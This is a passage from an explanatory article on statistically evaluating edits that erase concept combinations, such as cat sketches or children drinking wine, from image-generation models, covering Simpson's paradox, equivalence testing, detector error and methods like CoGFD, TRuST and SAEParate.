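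This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches, but this association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. Yule wrote about the paradox decades before Simpson. His textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, includes a table similar to the one above, showing whether parents pass an attribute to their children. Parent and child both have the attribute in 25% of male lines and 1% of female lines, as expected by chance in each group. When the records are combined, 43% of children whose parents have the attribute also have it, compared with 24% of other children.

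In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, Yule called the association in the whole record "total" and the association within a group "partial". He advised checking the partial associations before interpreting a total association physically.

An engineer who skipped this check and tried to remove the pooled association would need to lower the pooled overlap from 0.325 to 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. This is impossible if each prompt's margins stay fixed. With both margins at 0.8, the overlap on the notebook prompt can't go below 0.6. The overlap on the calendar prompt can be as low as zero, so the pooled overlap is at least 0.30 and the pooled odds ratio is at least 5.3.

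If the engineer holds only the averaged margins, the target becomes feasible. The edit closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence has the form derived earlier, with one penalty on cat sketches and one correction for each concept, the same for both prompts:

| After the edit | Both | Cat only | Sketch only | Neither | P(cat) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook prompt | 0.397 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.023 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
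| Calendar prompt | 0.008 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.582 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Pooled | 0.2025 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.3025 | 0.45 | 1 |

Cats and sketches are now independent in the pooled table, but they have become negatively associated within each prompt, where they had been independent. On the calendar prompt, each also appears more than twice as often as before. The corrections that protect the averages cause this increase. With the same penalty and no corrections, P(cat) would barely change on the calendar prompt, from 0.10 to 0.09, and would fall from 0.80 to 0.53 on the notebook prompt.

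A developer could also remove the pooled association by making the model draw cats 45% of the time and sketches 45% of the time on both prompts, but the model would then be ignoring what people asked for.

### Whether to pool

*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an example from Simpson's 1951 paper in which the odds ratio is 1.2 within each of two groups and 1.0 overall. If the numbers concern a medical treatment and the groups are men and women, 1.2 is the right answer and the treatment works. Simpson then imagined the same numbers for a pack of cards that a baby had played with, dirtying the red cards and the court cards more than the rest. Colour and rank are associated among the clean cards and among the dirty ones, but the sensible answer is that they are unrelated. The answers differ because being male or female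 comes before the treatment's outcome, whereas the dirt is a consequence of colour and rank.

A prompt comes before its image, so comparing images from the same prompt is the right way to judge what the model does. Grouping images by something that happens after they are generated can mislead. If users save every image that has a cat or is a sketch, and no others, the saved images will show a strong negative association between cats and sketches even when the model generates the two independently.

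A related property is *collapsibility*. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) gives Whittemore's definition, under which one can collapse a table over a variable, with respect to a given interaction, if that interaction has the same value in the full table and the collapsed table. When the odds ratio is the same on every prompt, Simpson's result is that the pooled odds ratio matches it only if cats are unrelated to the choice of prompt once one knows whether the image is a sketch, or sketches are unrelated to the choice of prompt once one knows whether there is a cat. The notebook example meets neither condition, since cats appear in 80% of notebook sketches and 10% of calendar sketches.

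The odds ratio can change under pooling even if cats are equally common on every prompt. Suppose half the images on each of two prompts contain a cat:

| | P(sketch given cat) | P(sketch given no cat) | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Pooled equally | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The difference of proportions stays at 0.4, but the odds ratio drops from 9 to 5.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Good and Mittal that, for several measures, equal balance across groups keeps the pooled value within the range of the group values. This does not hold for the odds ratio. That is a drawback of using a measure that doesn't depend on the margins, and a good reason to report odds ratios for each prompt separately.

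Switching measures doesn't remove the problem. In *Directionally collapsible parameterizations of multivariate binary distributions*, Rudas (2014) proves that, under two simple assumptions, any measure whose direction can never reverse under pooling has the same sign as a linear contrast of the cells, meaning a sum in which some cells are added and others subtracted. One example is P(both) + P(neither) − P(cat only) − P(sketch only). For the earlier table of rare cats and sketches, with margins of 0.10 and 0.05, this equals 0.70 even after the zero target has removed every cat sketch. The measure is therefore no use for checking this kind of edit, because it can indicate a positive association between two concepts that never occur together.

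### A different mix of requests

The edit to the notebook and calendar prompts holds the margins when each prompt makes up half of the requests. If the mix changes and both models stay as they are, the margins no longer match:

| Share of notebook requests | P(cat), original | P(cat), edited | Odds ratio, original | Odds ratio, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 8.2 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.8 | 1.00 |
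| 80% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 0.58 |

An edit that preserves the averaged margins under every mix of prompts must also preserve the margins for each prompt, because a mix can consist of a single prompt. The bound for "a sketch of a cat" shows that an edit that nearly removes the conjunction for that prompt can't preserve the prompt's margins. Such an edit can therefore preserve the averaged margins only under some mixes, and a developer who claims that it preserves them should name the mix.

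Nineteenth-century statisticians had the same trouble with death rates. Keiding and Clayton reproduce Harald Westergaard's figures for Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870, of whom 341 died. At national death rates, 301 deaths would have been expected, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But the expected number was 392 at the rates of the districts where the doctors lived, which made them look healthy. Statisticians can make populations comparable by applying each one's group rates to a single standard population, but Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher pointed out in 1915 that different standards give different answers and that there are usually objections to any choice.

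Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method separates the two influences. The change in an overall frequency is the sum of two parts:

- for each group, the change in its rate times its average share, added up;
- for each group, the change in its share times its average rate, added up.

Suppose notebook requests fall from 50% to 30% after the edit, perhaps because illustrators are unhappy with the results. The share of images with cats drops from 0.45 to about 0.355. By this method, a rise of about 0.023 is due to the edit and a fall of about 0.117 is due to the change in requests. A developer who looked only at the totals would blame the edit for the whole drop, although the edit could still be why users left.

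### Which promise a developer should make

Averaged margins suit a developer who cares about a collection of images as a whole. Someone who generates a million images from a fixed list of prompts, for example to train another model, knows π exactly and may want sketches to stay at 5% of the total. An unrequested sketch of a house disappoints nobody in that case, but a service that answers individual requests would deliver it to a user who didn't ask for a sketch.

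The case for prompt margins is strongest on open-ended prompts, where the frequencies are part of what the user gets. If "an animal in any style" produces cats with probability 0.3 and sketches with probability 0.2, the lower bound on the probability of a cat sketch is zero, so an edit can remove every cat sketch and keep both frequencies. If the two were independent before the edit, sketches would rise from 20% to about 29% of the images without a cat. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the user has left the choice of animal and style to the model.

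Google's Gemini app shows why open-ended and specific prompts need different treatment. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explains that Google tuned its image generator to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may well want a range. The tuning didn't account for prompts that "should clearly not show a range", such as those about particular historical contexts. Google wasn't removing a combination of concepts, but an edit that restores averages by adding cats and sketches wherever there is room could fail in the same way.

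For a service that takes requests, the best main promise is to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on prompts that name only one of the two concepts. This protects people who never asked for the combination, and it doesn't depend on the mix of requests. It conflicts with a target of zero cat sketches only because prompts for just a cat or just a sketch already produce a few by chance. The developer should preserve the whole output distribution, not just image quality, and should do the same for prompts that name neither concept.

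The developer also has to decide what the combined prompt should produce, since the promise doesn't specify this. If a user asks for a sketch of a cat, a photograph of a cat may be the right output, since it gives them half of what they asked for. If a user asks for children drinking wine, a refusal may be better than a picture of children with another drink, even though refusing disturbs the marginal distributions more.

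A developer who makes this promise has to accept that the averages will change. In the example of 1,000 requests, answering cat-sketch requests with cat photographs cuts the number of sketches from 95 to about 50, although people who ask for a sketch of something else still get one as often as before.

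## How to test whether only the combination has changed

A developer who promises to remove cat sketches and leave other requests alone can check this by sampling from the model before and after the edit. The developer needs to compare the conjunction, the margins and the odds ratio separately, because an edit can succeed on one and fail on another.

### The design

1. *Fix the prompts.* The evaluator writes down the prompts and their shares before seeing any results. The list should include prompts for both concepts, for each one alone and for neither, so that it can test any of the three promises above.
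2. *Sample both models.* The prompts, settings and random seeds should be the same for each. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, did this with 5,056 prompts and four images per prompt.
3. *Label the outputs.* Both detectors examine every image. Human raters shouldn't know which model produced it.
4. *Estimate the tables.* Each model gets one table for the whole sample and one for each group of prompts.
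5. *Compare the results* against tolerances chosen in advance.

Suppose 10,000 outputs from each model give these counts:

| | Both | Cat only | Sketch only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 800 | 300 | 8,700 |
| After | 20 | 950 | 330 | 8,700 |

A probability p estimated from n independent outputs has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the logarithm of the odds ratio, CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio* gives

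standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the four counts. Before the edit this is √(1/200 + 1/800 + 1/300 + 1/8,700) ≈ 0.10. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 6.0 to 8.8.

To compare two independent samples, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* uses this rule for the ratio of two odds ratios, working with their logarithms. The results are:

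| | Before | After | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(cat and sketch) | 0.020 | 0.002 | −0.018 | −0.021 to −0.015 |
| P(cat) | 0.100 | 0.097 | −0.003 | −0.011 to 0.005 |
| P(sketch) | 0.050 | 0.035 | −0.015 | −0.021 to −0.009 |
| Odds ratio | 7.25 | 0.56 | × 0.077 | × 0.047 to × 0.126 |

The edit removed most of the cat sketches and reversed the association, but it also made sketches overall 30% less common. An evaluator who looked only at the odds ratio would miss that drop. The result for cats is inconclusive.

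The smallest cell usually determines the precision of the odds ratio. After the edit, the cell with the 20 remaining cat sketches contributes more than nine tenths of the variance of the log odds ratio. Yule's Leicester smallpox records have the same problem, since only two of the 357 patients were vaccinated people who died. Pohle and colleagues calculate a 90% interval for Yule's Q of 0.59 to 0.96, or an odds ratio of about 4 to 46.

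These formulas also assume independent outputs. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 prompts from a service's traffic and draws 100 images from each. If each prompt produces cats either always or never, the 10,000 images contain no more information about P(cat) than one image per prompt would, and the standard error is 0.03 instead of 0.003. Using more prompts with fewer images each is better. The evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole prompts and recalculating the table.

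### When no cat sketches appear

If the true rate of cat sketches is z, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − z)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when z is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate. After 10,000 outputs without a cat sketch, the rate could still be 300 in a million. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million outputs without one.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that the treatment never causes it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99%, for example, the limit is about 4.6/n.

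*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 5% of requests ask for a cat sketch, a sample of 10,000 ordinary requests contains only about 500 such requests, so the upper limit for them is 0.6%. If all 10,000 requests ask for a cat sketch, the limit falls to 0.03%. Other prompts still need their own sample, because they may produce cat sketches by chance.

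The odds ratio is much less useful here. The CBU statistics Wiki suggests adding one half to every count when one of them is zero. With counts of 0, 1,000, 500 and 8,500, the estimate is then about 0.008, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.14, and it depends almost entirely on the choice of one half. Pohle and colleagues' large-sample formulas for Q exclude empty cells. An evaluator should therefore report the upper limit on the conjunction instead.

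### Showing that a margin stayed the same

Suppose an edit deletes the cat sketches, which lowers P(cat) from 0.10 to 0.082. With 1,000 outputs from each model, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would miss this drop about 70% of the time. A typical result would be 100 cats before the edit and 82 after, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.043 for the size of the drop. These data are compatible with both no change and the loss of two fifths of the cats.

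In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned doctors against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference. They considered this a far greater problem than treating every significant difference as important.

An *equivalence test* takes as its null hypothesis that the margin has changed by at least some amount δ, rather than that it hasn't changed. The evaluator chooses δ before sampling, calculates a 90% interval for the change, and declares the margins equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a fall of δ or more and one for a rise of δ or more. Statistics can't determine δ, which depends on how much change users would tolerate. For example, a δ of 0.005 is a twentieth of P(cat) but a tenth of P(sketch).

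Estimating a change in P(cat) to within 0.005, with 95% confidence, requires

n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.005² ≈ 28,000

outputs from each model. An equivalence test with δ = 0.005 needs even more. With 28,000 outputs per model, an edit that left P(cat) exactly unchanged would pass only about a quarter of the time, because the observed difference must be close to zero for the whole interval to fit. A 90% chance of passing takes about 78,000. With 10,000 outputs per model, as in the example above, the interval is too wide to pass whatever the result.

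Ordinary tests have the opposite problem with very large samples, where they flag differences too small to matter. With a million outputs per model, a fall from 0.100 to 0.099 would be statistically significant, but it would easily pass the equivalence test.

### Using the same seeds

Using the same prompts and seeds for both models can greatly reduce the number of images needed. With 10,000 pairs, the change in P(cat) depends only on the pairs in which one image has a cat and the other doesn't. If 60 pairs lost a cat and 30 gained one, the change is (30 − 60)/10,000 = −0.003, the same as in the table. Its standard error is about √(60 + 30)/10,000 ≈ 0.00095, compared with 0.0042 for independent samples. The 90% interval runs from −0.0046 to −0.0014, so cats have become slightly rarer but the margin passes the equivalence test. Pairing helps only if the edit leaves most images nearly as they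 were, and it has no benefit if the same seed produces unrelated images in the two models.

*Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* describes an odds ratio calculated only from such pairs. Here that ratio would be 30/60, which compares gains with losses and doesn't measure the association between cats and sketches.

Each pair has four labels: cat before, sketch before, cat after and sketch after. Rudas and Bergsma discuss this kind of repeated measurement. One of their hypotheses, that a treatment leaves the distribution of each variable unchanged but makes the two variables independent, corresponds exactly to the independence target. One can test it as a single model of the 16-cell table of labels. For a similar hypothesis, Rudas and Bergsma point out that separate tests can't generally be combined into one with a known error rate, because the tests use the same units.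 The formula for comparing odds ratios from independent samples doesn't apply to these pairs, but resampling whole pairs works.

A developer who wants to claim equivalence should still use equivalence tests, because failing to reject Rudas and Bergsma's hypothesis doesn't prove it. If the claim requires every test to pass at the 5% level, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, even with paired data.

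### Fixing the totals in the sample

Deciding in advance how many images of each kind to inspect also saves effort. But this fixes totals in the sample, which are different from the probabilities the edit is supposed to preserve.

Stern and colleagues showed that, under the conditions described earlier, fixing one set of totals, such as the numbers of images with and without cats, does not change inference about the odds ratio. Their result also covers interactions among three concepts, so an evaluator could inspect a set number of images for each combination of cat and sketch, count how many contain yarn, and still estimate the three-way interaction.

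Fixing both the row and column totals changes the inference. Stern and colleagues use a table with counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1, whose row totals and column totals are both 8 and 2. Once these totals are fixed, the first count can only be 6, 7 or 8, and the ten observations lead to a different posterior distribution for the odds ratio than they would if both sets of totals were not fixed.

Fisher's exact test, a common test for small tables, treats the row and column totals as fixed even when the evaluator fixed neither. Fisher argued in 1935 that this is justified if the totals alone contain no information about the association, and statisticians have debated that condition ever since. *Information lost by conditioning on the random margins in a two-by-two table* (Schervish, Kadane and colleagues, 2025) proves that the totals usually do contain some, but that their share of the information about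 the odds ratio approaches zero as the sample grows. When only the sample size n is fixed and the true odds ratio is 1, the share is exactly 1/n, which is a tenth for 10 images and a ten-thousandth for 10,000.

The choice therefore matters little for an automated evaluation with thousands of outputs, but it could matter for a small set labelled by hand. The proof assumes that all four cells have positive probability, so it doesn't cover a zero target.

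### Detector errors

Larger samples don't correct mistakes by the detectors. Random mistakes usually make an association look weaker, while shared mistakes can create one:

| | Both | Cat only | Sketch only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True table with an association | 200 | 800 | 300 | 8,700 | 7.25 |
| Labels with random errors | 255 | 1,145 | 695 | 7,905 | 2.5 |
| True table with independence | 50 | 950 | 450 | 8,550 | 1 |
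| Labels with shared errors | 150 | 950 | 450 | 8,450 | 3.0 |

In the second row, each detector gives the wrong answer on 5% of images, independently of the other. Most images contain neither concept, so each detector produces more false positives than misses. The measured P(cat) rises to 0.14 and the measured P(sketch) to 0.095, while the measured odds ratio drops by almost two thirds.

In the last row, both detectors give false positives on the same 100 images, perhaps grainy black-and-white photographs of small dogs. These are their only errors, but they triple the apparent number of cat sketches and make two independent concepts look associated. Using one vision-language model to detect both concepts could make such errors more likely.

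If the errors are independent and their rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them. With a measured P(cat) of 0.14 and 5% errors in each direction, the true P(cat) is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.10. Shared errors are harder to correct because they can't be found from each detector's error rate alone. People need to label a sample of images for both concepts and compare each pair of labels with the detectors' outputs. They should do this for both models, because the edit may change the errors. If it makes images blurrier, for example, both detectors may miss more, and the conjunction will seem to fall further than it did.

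Detector errors also matter when the target is zero cat sketches. With the same random 5% error rate, the detectors would report about 93 cat sketches in 10,000 images that contained none, so people should check every image that both detectors flag. The detectors would also miss about 10% of real cat sketches, which raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 3.3/n.

Saha and colleagues used four different AI models to check the same images. For concepts that should be kept, the unedited generator's accuracy was between 91.8% and 92.2% according to all four. This agreement makes a large error by any one of them less likely, but they could still make the same mistakes.

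### What the usual scores measure

According to Saha and colleagues, the standard evaluation of concept erasure uses accuracy on erased concepts, accuracy on other concepts, and several measures of image quality or fit. Unlearning research also uses forget quality and retain loss, whose exact definitions vary.

| Score | What it measures | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | How closely an image matches a text, using numerical representations of both | Whether a poor match to "a sketch of a cat" lacks the cat, the style or both |
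| Classifier accuracy | The share of images that show what the prompt named | How often concepts appear when nobody asked for them |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | The distance between two sets of images, based on averages and covariances of their features | Whether a change comes from image quality or from concept frequencies |
| Forget quality | How similar the edited model is to a retrained one on the material to forget | Whether the parts keep their margins elsewhere |
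| Retain loss | The average prediction error on examples to keep | Whether the model still produces each concept as often |

Classifier accuracy comes closest to the table of counts, since it already requires a detector. But an edit could score perfectly on the prompts "a cat" and "a sketch" while doubling the number of unrequested sketches when a prompt asks for a calendar picture. Running both detectors on every image, including images from prompts that name neither concept, would reveal the increase.

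Even a complete table can miss misplaced attributes, such as the blue dog described earlier, so Saha and colleagues check for them separately. In one of their examples, a model with "couch" erased draws blue plants when prompted for a blue couch and a potted plant.

Researchers often measure forget quality in language models as the p-value of a test comparing the edited model with the retrained one, and count a high value as good forgetting. Relying on this measure can repeat the mistake that Altman and Bland describe, because a small test set can give a high p-value even if the two models are quite different.

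Retain loss can be lower for an edit that changes the margins than for one that preserves them. Suppose the retain set consists of everything except cat sketches, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of its images. Deleting cat sketches and rescaling makes every other image about 2% more likely, which lowers the loss by 0.020 nats. Setting the probability of cat sketches to zero while holding both margins fixed lowers it by only 0.013 nats. A developer who chose between these edits by retain loss would pick the first, which makes cats and sketches rarer overall.

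## Experiments that erase combinations from image models

Published experiments on erasing combinations report CLIP scores and classifier accuracy, not tables of counts. Working out the effect on the marginal distributions therefore takes some arithmetic, and is easier with an understanding of how these models use a prompt.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Training a diffusion model starts with a real image x₀ and random noise ε. At step t, the training program mixes them:

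x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises to 1,000, so the mixture becomes nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t, t and the image's caption, and learns to predict ε. Generation runs from t = 1,000 down to t = 0, removing some of the predicted noise at each step, so its early steps have the highest t. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands.

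The prompt comes in through *cross-attention* layers. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. At each location in the image, the network computes a query Q and compares it with a key K for each token. It then mixes the tokens' values V according to how well they match:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. An area that is turning into a cat can draw heavily on the token "cat", while every area can draw on "sketch". The same weights compute the keys and values for all prompts, so changing them to spoil "a sketch of a cat" may also affect "a sketch of a house". Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, review evidence that these layers hold much of what the model knows about concepts, which is why many erasure methods edit them.

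### CoGFD and its graph of phrasings

Nie and colleagues built CoGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling) to erase concept combinations. Because one theme can be phrased in many ways, CoGFD first needs a list of those phrasings.

It gets the list from GPT-4, as a graph with three kinds of link. For "kids drink wine", the graph contains:

| Link | Entries |
|---|---|
| Conjunction (the parts) | "kid", "drink", "wine" |
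| Equivalence (the same meaning) | "children consume wine" |
| Inclusion (related combinations on the theme) | "minor imbibes wine", "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" |

The parts also have their own entries in the graph, such as "toddler" and "adolescent" for "kid". One copy of GPT-4 writes the graph, and another checks it until it finds no more errors. The draft included "youth drinks beverage", which the check narrowed to alcoholic beverages. Without that correction, training would have pushed the model away from generating pictures of teenagers drinking lemonade.

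### The two-part loss

CoGFD then trains on combinations from the graph, using the loss given earlier. The term α exp[−D(m)] falls as the edited model's noise predictions for the combination move away from the original's, and the term (1 − α) exp[D(c₁) + … + D(c_k)] grows if the predictions for the parts move away too. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1. All the distances are zero when training begins, so a small rise in D for the combination lowers the loss by 0.1 per unit, while the same rise for the parts raises it by 0.9 per unit. As the combination moves further from its original behaviour, exp[−D(m)] flattens out, so each further rise in D(m) lowers the loss by less.

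Nothing in this loss protects prompts that name neither concept. Nie and colleagues limit the damage there by changing only the cross-attention layers.

They chose the early steps because the concepts in a combination have to come together while the image's main structures form. To test this, they trained on different ranges of steps, and also removed each kind of link from the graph. The CLIP scores were:

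| Version | Combinations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| CoGFD, t from 750 to 1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| CoGFD, t from 990 to 1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |
| CoGFD, t from 500 to 750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| CoGFD, t from 0 to 250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| No conjunction links | 20.77 | 25.02 |
| No equivalence links | 27.72 | 28.10 |
| No inclusion links | 24.61 | 27.91 |

The standard version lowers the score for combinations by 10.75 points and the score for their parts by 1.65. Training on only the last quarter of the steps has little effect on combinations but lowers the score for their parts almost as much as the standard version does. Training on only the noisiest 1% of the steps produces nearly the full effect.

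Without the conjunction links, CoGFD can't identify the parts it needs to protect, and their score falls by 6.4 points instead of 1.65.

These scores are hard to interpret because a low CLIP score can't show which concept is missing or how many images still contain the combination.

Nie and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two scores during training. It was 81.8% for CoGFD and between 88.5% and 99.2% for four other methods. They took CoGFD's lower correlation as evidence that it separates a combination from its parts. But correlation doesn't measure how much one score changes relative to the other. It would be perfect even if the score for the parts fell by only one point for every ten that the score for the combination fell.

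### Results on themes and on object-style pairs

Nie and colleagues compared CoGFD with five methods designed for single concepts:

- Concept Ablation (CA) makes the target behave like a chosen anchor concept.
- Forget-Me-Not (FMN) reduces the attention that goes to the target's words.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the cross-attention weights with a formula, so that the target maps to something else.
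- Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the model's predictions to point away from the target.
- SalUn changes only the weights with the strongest gradients for the target.

In a test on ten themes, such as underage drinking, each method received one phrasing to erase. The researchers then generated five images for each of 99 other phrasings, and human raters checked whether the images fitted the theme. CoGFD produced far fewer unwanted images than the other methods on all ten themes. This is good evidence that the graph helps CoGFD generalise, but weaker evidence for the loss, because the other methods never received the extra phrasings from the graph. Some of them might have done much better with the same list.

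A second test used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 painting styles. Nie and colleagues erased 100 object-style pairs, one at a time, then used classifiers to check the images for other pairs. If the erased pair is a cat in sketch style, "same object" refers to cats in other styles and "same style" refers to sketches of other things:

| | Object accuracy, same object | Object accuracy, nothing shared | Style accuracy, same style | Style accuracy, nothing shared |
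|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| CA | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

CoGFD does best in every column. Its losses on objects and styles seem to have different causes. Object accuracy falls by 5.1 points when the prompt contains the object from the erased pair and by 4.2 points when it shares nothing with that pair, so most of the loss seems to be general damage from fine-tuning. Style accuracy falls by 6.6 points on shared styles and only 1.3 on unrelated ones, which suggests that erasing a cat sketch damages sketches in particular.

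Nie and colleagues kept training each model until accuracy for both the object and the style reached zero on the target prompt, so a prompt for a cat in sketch style produced neither a cat nor a sketch. If both accuracies also started at 98.8% on that prompt, the sum of the two prompt margins fell from 1.976 to zero. By the bound for combined prompts, a fall of 0.976 would have been enough to remove every cat sketch, so the edit lowered the sum about twice as much as necessary.

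The rule may also make the other methods look worse than they are. SalUn damages styles much more than objects. A model trained with it might have stopped producing cat sketches as soon as the sketch style disappeared, but the rule required more training until the cat was gone too. A fairer rule would stop training when no image generated for the target prompt contains both the object and the style.

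### TRuST: finding the weights again at each step

CoGFD adjusts all the cross-attention weights. TRuST, which Mansi and colleagues introduced, adjusts only a few of them and chooses them afresh after every update:

1. Generate images for the target prompt and calculate their CLIP score.
2. Calculate how strongly the score responds to each weight in the query, key and value matrices.
3. Select the weights whose response is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
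4. Update only those weights, then start again.

Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights *concept neurons*. They found 14 for "dog" and 23 for Van Gogh's style. Setting the Van Gogh weights to zero removed the style but spoiled unrelated images, and setting the dog weights to zero didn't stop the model from drawing dogs. So the selected weights can also affect other images, and they may not be the only weights that produce the target. TRuST retrains them instead of deleting them.

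SalUn also selects weights, but only once, before training. When Mansi and colleagues made it reselect weights at each step, it needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and did less damage to nearby concepts, but the extra calculations raised the running time from two hours to six. They attribute TRuST's larger gains partly to its use of CLIP, whereas SalUn selects weights by the error in the predicted noise.

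TRuST has two alternative losses. One penalises the number of concept neurons. The other, which worked better for combinations, reduces how sensitive the predicted noise is to those neurons. Both include a term that preserves the model's noise predictions on ordinary captioned photographs. Unlike CoGFD's loss, neither has a term for the individual concepts in the combination being erased.

Erasing one combination lowered the CLIP score on its prompts from 31.32 to 19.34. After Mansi and colleagues erased four combinations, including "child drinking alcohol" and "drunk person driving a car", the score on the target prompts was 21.09. Scores on other prompts stayed between 30.0 and 30.8. A serious loss in one or two concepts would not show up in those averages, because they cover many prompts unrelated to children, alcohol or cars.

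In a direct comparison, TRuST kept higher CLIP scores for the parts of the combination than CoGFD did, and it needed 60 training steps and 15 minutes, compared with 150 steps and 30 minutes for CoGFD. Nie and colleagues tuned only the cross-attention layers in CoGFD, so Mansi and colleagues are wrong to attribute its weaker preservation to tuning the whole model. TRuST may preserve more because it tunes fewer weights, uses separate preservation data or trains for less time.

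Mansi and colleagues also tried erasing a relation between two things, which they call *conditional* erasure. They erased "cat on the table" and tried to keep "cat under the table". Cat and table detectors would both fire on either picture, so the two-concept table can't represent this edit without a third detector for "on". The pairwise margin for cat and table can then stay the same if cats move from the top of the table to the floor.

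The edited models mostly did what Mansi and colleagues wanted, according to TIFA, a score based on a model's answers to questions about each image. However, the loss that reduces sensitivity sometimes removed the cat or the table from the image. Mansi and colleagues accept this because the image then complies with the policy, but it would be a failure for a developer who had promised to keep cats and tables as common as before.

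To test what survives when a prompt names something erased, they erased the style of Van Gogh and generated images for 300 prompts that asked for various objects in that style. The score for the style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the score for the objects fell from 0.933 to 0.817. Most of the objects remain, so this is much closer to the minimum loss than CoGFD's stopping rule allows. The object losses were concentrated in roses, flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted. They erased only a single style, though, and the same test on an erased combination would be more informative.

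### Giving each pair its own features

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, erase concepts without changing the diffusion model's weights. Their method, SAEParate, uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that converts the activations of one layer into a long list of features, keeps only a few of them active, and converts them back. The list has 20,480 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. To erase a target, the method finds the features that are much more active for it than for other images and multiplies them by a negative number while the model generates the image.

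An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations using few features, so training favors shared features. If one feature is used for everything in cartoon style, suppressing it to remove cartoon dogs also damages cartoon flowers. SAEParate therefore adds a *contrastive* loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same object and style and pushes different combinations apart, in effect making "dog in cartoon style" a concept of its own. Combinations that share a style, such as cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers, are hard to separate, so they count four times as much in the part of the loss that pushes combinations apart.

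The results on UnlearnCanvas, in percent, include two earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders, SAeUron and SAEmnesia:

| | Target removed | Same style kept | Same object kept | Unrelated pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
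| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |

SAEmnesia assigns a single feature to each concept. Kim, Jung and colleagues adapted it to assign a single feature to each pair of concepts, but it still lost almost nine in ten of the images that shared the target's object. So assigning a feature to each pair isn't enough on its own to preserve those images.

These figures aren't enough to rank SAEParate and CoGFD, whose scores look similar. Kim, Jung and colleagues didn't include CoGFD or TRuST in their comparison, and the methods tested by both groups scored very differently in the two sets of results. On the same benchmark, UCE kept 87.3% of same-object images in Nie and colleagues' test and 5.7% in Kim, Jung and colleagues' test. Differences in how researchers set up and run a method can evidently affect scores more than differences between methods do.

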